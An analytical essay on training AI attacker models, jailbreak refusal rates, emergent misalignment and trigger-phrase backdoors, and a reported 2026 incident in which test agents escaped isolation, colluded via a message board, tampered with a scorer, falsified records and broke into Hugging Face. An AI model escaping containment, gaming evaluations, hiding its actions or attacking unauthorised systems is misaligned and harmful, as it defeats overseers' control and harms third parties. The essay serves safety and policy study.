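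The AI Security Institute increasingly sees network-hacking skills as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If that is right, a ban on training specialised attackers would leave most of the network-hacking risk in place. But comparing finished models can't show how much hacking practice each had in training. Testing GPT-Red and GPT-5.5, the model it started from, on the same cyber range would help show whether training on prompt injection carries over to other attacks.

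Developers counter misuse of general models mainly by training them to refuse. SecurityWeek reports that GPT-6 Astra declined 91.5% of cyber-related jailbreak attempts in OpenAI's tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made 20 would still have an 83% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. The remaining protection has to come from monitoring and from banning accounts that keep trying.

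### Does learning to attack change the rest of the model?

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that narrow training can change a model's behaviour broadly. They fine-tuned models on about 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on this work, the models then began to give toxic and otherwise harmful responses to general prompts as well. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o gave none.

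Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code didn't cause it, so fine-tuning on code wasn't enough. Training on the same insecure code didn't cause it either if the user had requested that code for an educational purpose, such as a security class. The models apparently learned from what the assistant seemed to be doing, which in the original examples was quietly harming a user who had asked for help.

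In another version, the examples contained insecure code only when the request included a trigger phrase. The resulting model misbehaved only when the trigger was present, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the problem.

Later work at Anthropic fits the same explanation. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks during reinforcement learning also became willing to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. When the training prompts presented the cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared. More varied safety training also prevented the wider misbehaviour, but safety training on chat-style prompts alone made the model behave well in chat and not when it worked as an agent.

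These results suggest that attack training with a stated defensive purpose is much less dangerous than training a model to harm people secretly. GPT-Red follows its instructions, and the private data it steals in training is simulated. Wallace and colleagues also trained it on ordinary tasks, including honesty and instruction-following, which may have protected its general behaviour.

In the educational comparison, models imitated a few thousand examples, whereas GPT-Red was trained with reinforcement learning at the scale of a production model and repeatedly rewarded for successfully deceiving other models. A label such as "this is a test" might matter less after so much practice. Wallace and colleagues report no test of whether GPT-Red became misaligned outside its attacks, so the question is open for the largest attack-training run anyone has described.

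An experiment could largely settle whether training a model to attack makes it more harmful in other settings, and whether stating in the prompts that the target's owner has given permission reduces that effect. Researchers would train one copy of a model on attack tasks with that statement, another on the same tasks without it, and a third on ordinary tasks only. They would then ask all three models questions unrelated to the attack tasks, watch them work as agents, and count the harmful responses.

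Keeping the attacker and defender as separate models limits the damage if attack training does have side effects. Users never talk to GPT-Red, and GPT-5.6 practised resisting its attacks, not writing them. Systems that use the same weights for both roles don't have this protection. Self-play SWE-RL, for example, trains one model both to insert bugs into software and to repair them. This looks rather like Betley's insecure-code training, except that the prompt openly asks for the bug. Testing such a model on jailbreaks or bug-fixing would not show whether it had become more harmful in other ways.

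### Attacks that nobody authorised

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into systems they had no permission to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They also attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

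*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found in the agents' records. About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. An unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%. The agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it.

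The models therefore appear to have been cheating on a test, and they were skilled enough to break into another company in the process. Some agents also falsified records of their actions to hide their cheating from the scorer, but the investigators found that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigation was limited because nearly all the data covered a single week and the agreement with OpenAI excluded questions such as how well the safeguards had worked.

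Training in attack probably wasn't the only cause of the Hugging Face break-in. In May, agents training on ordinary tasks had already started leaving each other messages and looking for ways around their restrictions. One was trying to complete a spreadsheet but couldn't reach the files it needed. The agents shared a persistence that offensive skill made much more harmful. OpenAI concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

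OpenAI's best defence is that customers don't use its models under these conditions. The main model was a prototype that it never intended to release, and OpenAI maintains that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. But testing a model's full attacking ability often requires disabling safeguards, so the isolation around the test has to hold without them. OpenAI's staff also missed warnings. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over an internal system, and took it offline. Testing resumed on 7 July, the day before the agents began the activity that led to Hugging Face.

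GPT-Red's training partly guards against this kind of behaviour. Software checks each attack and gives no reward for one that breaks the rules, which discourages GPT-Red from submitting attacks outside its threat model. But the check wouldn't necessarily reveal what GPT-Red did with its tools before submitting, which is when the ExploitGym agents caused the harm.

It is unclear whether newer models are better at staying within bounds. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was far less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to bypass safety restrictions. In September, however, the AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks reach a target through software or services it depends on. Both findings could be true if the tests measured different behaviour. The problem isn't confined to one company's laboratory,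 since the institute has also published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during its own cyber testing.

The incident also raised the question of when a developer should stop developing a model. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level of cyber capability if, without human help, it can build working attacks on previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI promises to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

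Several safety experts told Beatrice Nolan of *Fortune* (2026) that the models behind the break-in seemed to qualify. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, added that the wording about severity leaves room for dispute. OpenAI did not answer the question directly at the time. It later launched GPT-6.2 Astra with a Critical rating, so in practice the rating has done more to determine which safeguards a model needs than whether OpenAI releases it.

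### Who should have access to an attacker?

Withholding an attacking model helps only until someone else has an equally good one. In 2025, open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, and the gap was smaller in tests it published in 2026. The institute cautions that these results don't predict how soon open models will match the leading models' more recent jumps in ability. According to a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, the ability to find vulnerabilities is likely to spread beyond any single model. A delay of a few months may still help if defenders use it to repair their systems.

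Withholding GPT-Red also has a drawback, because outsiders can't use it to test their own agents. OpenAI can test GPT-5.6 against it, but a company that builds an agent on another developer's model can't run the same test, and independent researchers can't use it to check the published results.

Giving less restricted models only to vetted users is a compromise. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refuses fewer security requests, for defenders it had approved. It also expanded Daybreak, its programme for giving defenders access to such models and tools. Many defenders had been complaining about high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A request to show that a flaw is exploitable looks much the same whether it comes from the system's owner or an intruder, so checking the person can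 work better than checking the request.

But vetting depends on the developer's judgement of who counts as a defender, and an approved account can be stolen or misused. Small organisations may also struggle to qualify for access or to use it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre already expects a divide between organisations that can keep pace with AI-enabled threats and those that can't, and restricted access could widen it.

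Other researchers publish their methods in full. Paulus and colleagues released the code for AdvGame and describe the resulting attacker as a general-purpose tool that people can use directly to probe other models. Others can therefore repeat the training, check the results and test models that the original researchers never considered, but someone with bad intentions can do the same at modest cost.

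Publishing code is less risky than publishing the trained attacker's weights. Someone with only the code still needs a base model, hardware and enough skill to make the training work, while someone with the weights can start attacking at once. The publisher also can't withdraw downloaded copies of the weights. The case for openness is strongest for small attacker models, which add little to what criminals can already do but are good enough for academic research. Vetted access seems better for an attacker as strong as GPT-Red, at least until the models in use can resist most of its attacks.

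### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

The case for building attackers depends on defenders being able to use them first. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) presents automated red teaming of a browser agent as a way to find and patch attacks before criminals use them. Defenders also have access to source code, logs and internal records that most intruders lack. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes how AI could also help defenders detect intrusions and automate their response.

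The case against training models to attack is that repair is slower than attack. Defenders have to write a repair, check that it doesn't break anything, and get everyone to install it. City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure* reports a warning from the National Cyber Security Centre that the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its use in attacks has fallen to days, and could shrink to hours with AI.

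A simple calculation shows what matters most. Suppose a defender finds a flaw and needs R days to repair it everywhere. An attacker finds the same flaw H days after the defender and needs A days to build a working attack. The system is then exposed for

max(0, R − H − A) days.

The table uses invented numbers:

| Defender's head start (H) | Time to build the attack (A) | Time to repair (R) | Exposure |
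|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5 days | 30 days | None |
| None | 5 days | 30 days | 25 days |
| None | 5 hours | 30 days | Almost 30 days |
| None | 5 hours | 3 days | Almost 3 days |

In this example, speeding up the attack from days to hours adds only about five days of exposure, because attacks were already fast. Speeding up the repair removes 27 days of exposure, and giving defenders a month's head start removes all of it. Defenders who can test early and update quickly therefore gain the most from a trained attacker. The operator of a website can often repair it for every user at once, while a hospital with old equipment may wait months for a repair or never get one.

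The calculation holds only if the defender finds the flaw. Defenders may benefit when both sides use similar models, because models often miss the same flaws, as the eight frontier code reviewers did. An attacker with the same tool as the defender would mostly find flaws the defender had already had the chance to repair. RUSI's commentary suggests that the advantage would then shift to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills or help from an insider. An attacker with a better model, or one willing to spend far more on the search, would still find flaws the defender had missed.

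Prompt injection is harder to fix than most software flaws. Adding the ownership check permanently fixes one flaw in the file service, but no single line of code causes a model to obey a planted instruction. A developer has to retrain the model, which takes much longer than editing a function and makes attacks less likely to succeed without guaranteeing that they fail. Until the new model is ready, the developer has to rely on other protections, such as limiting what the agent can do without a person's approval.
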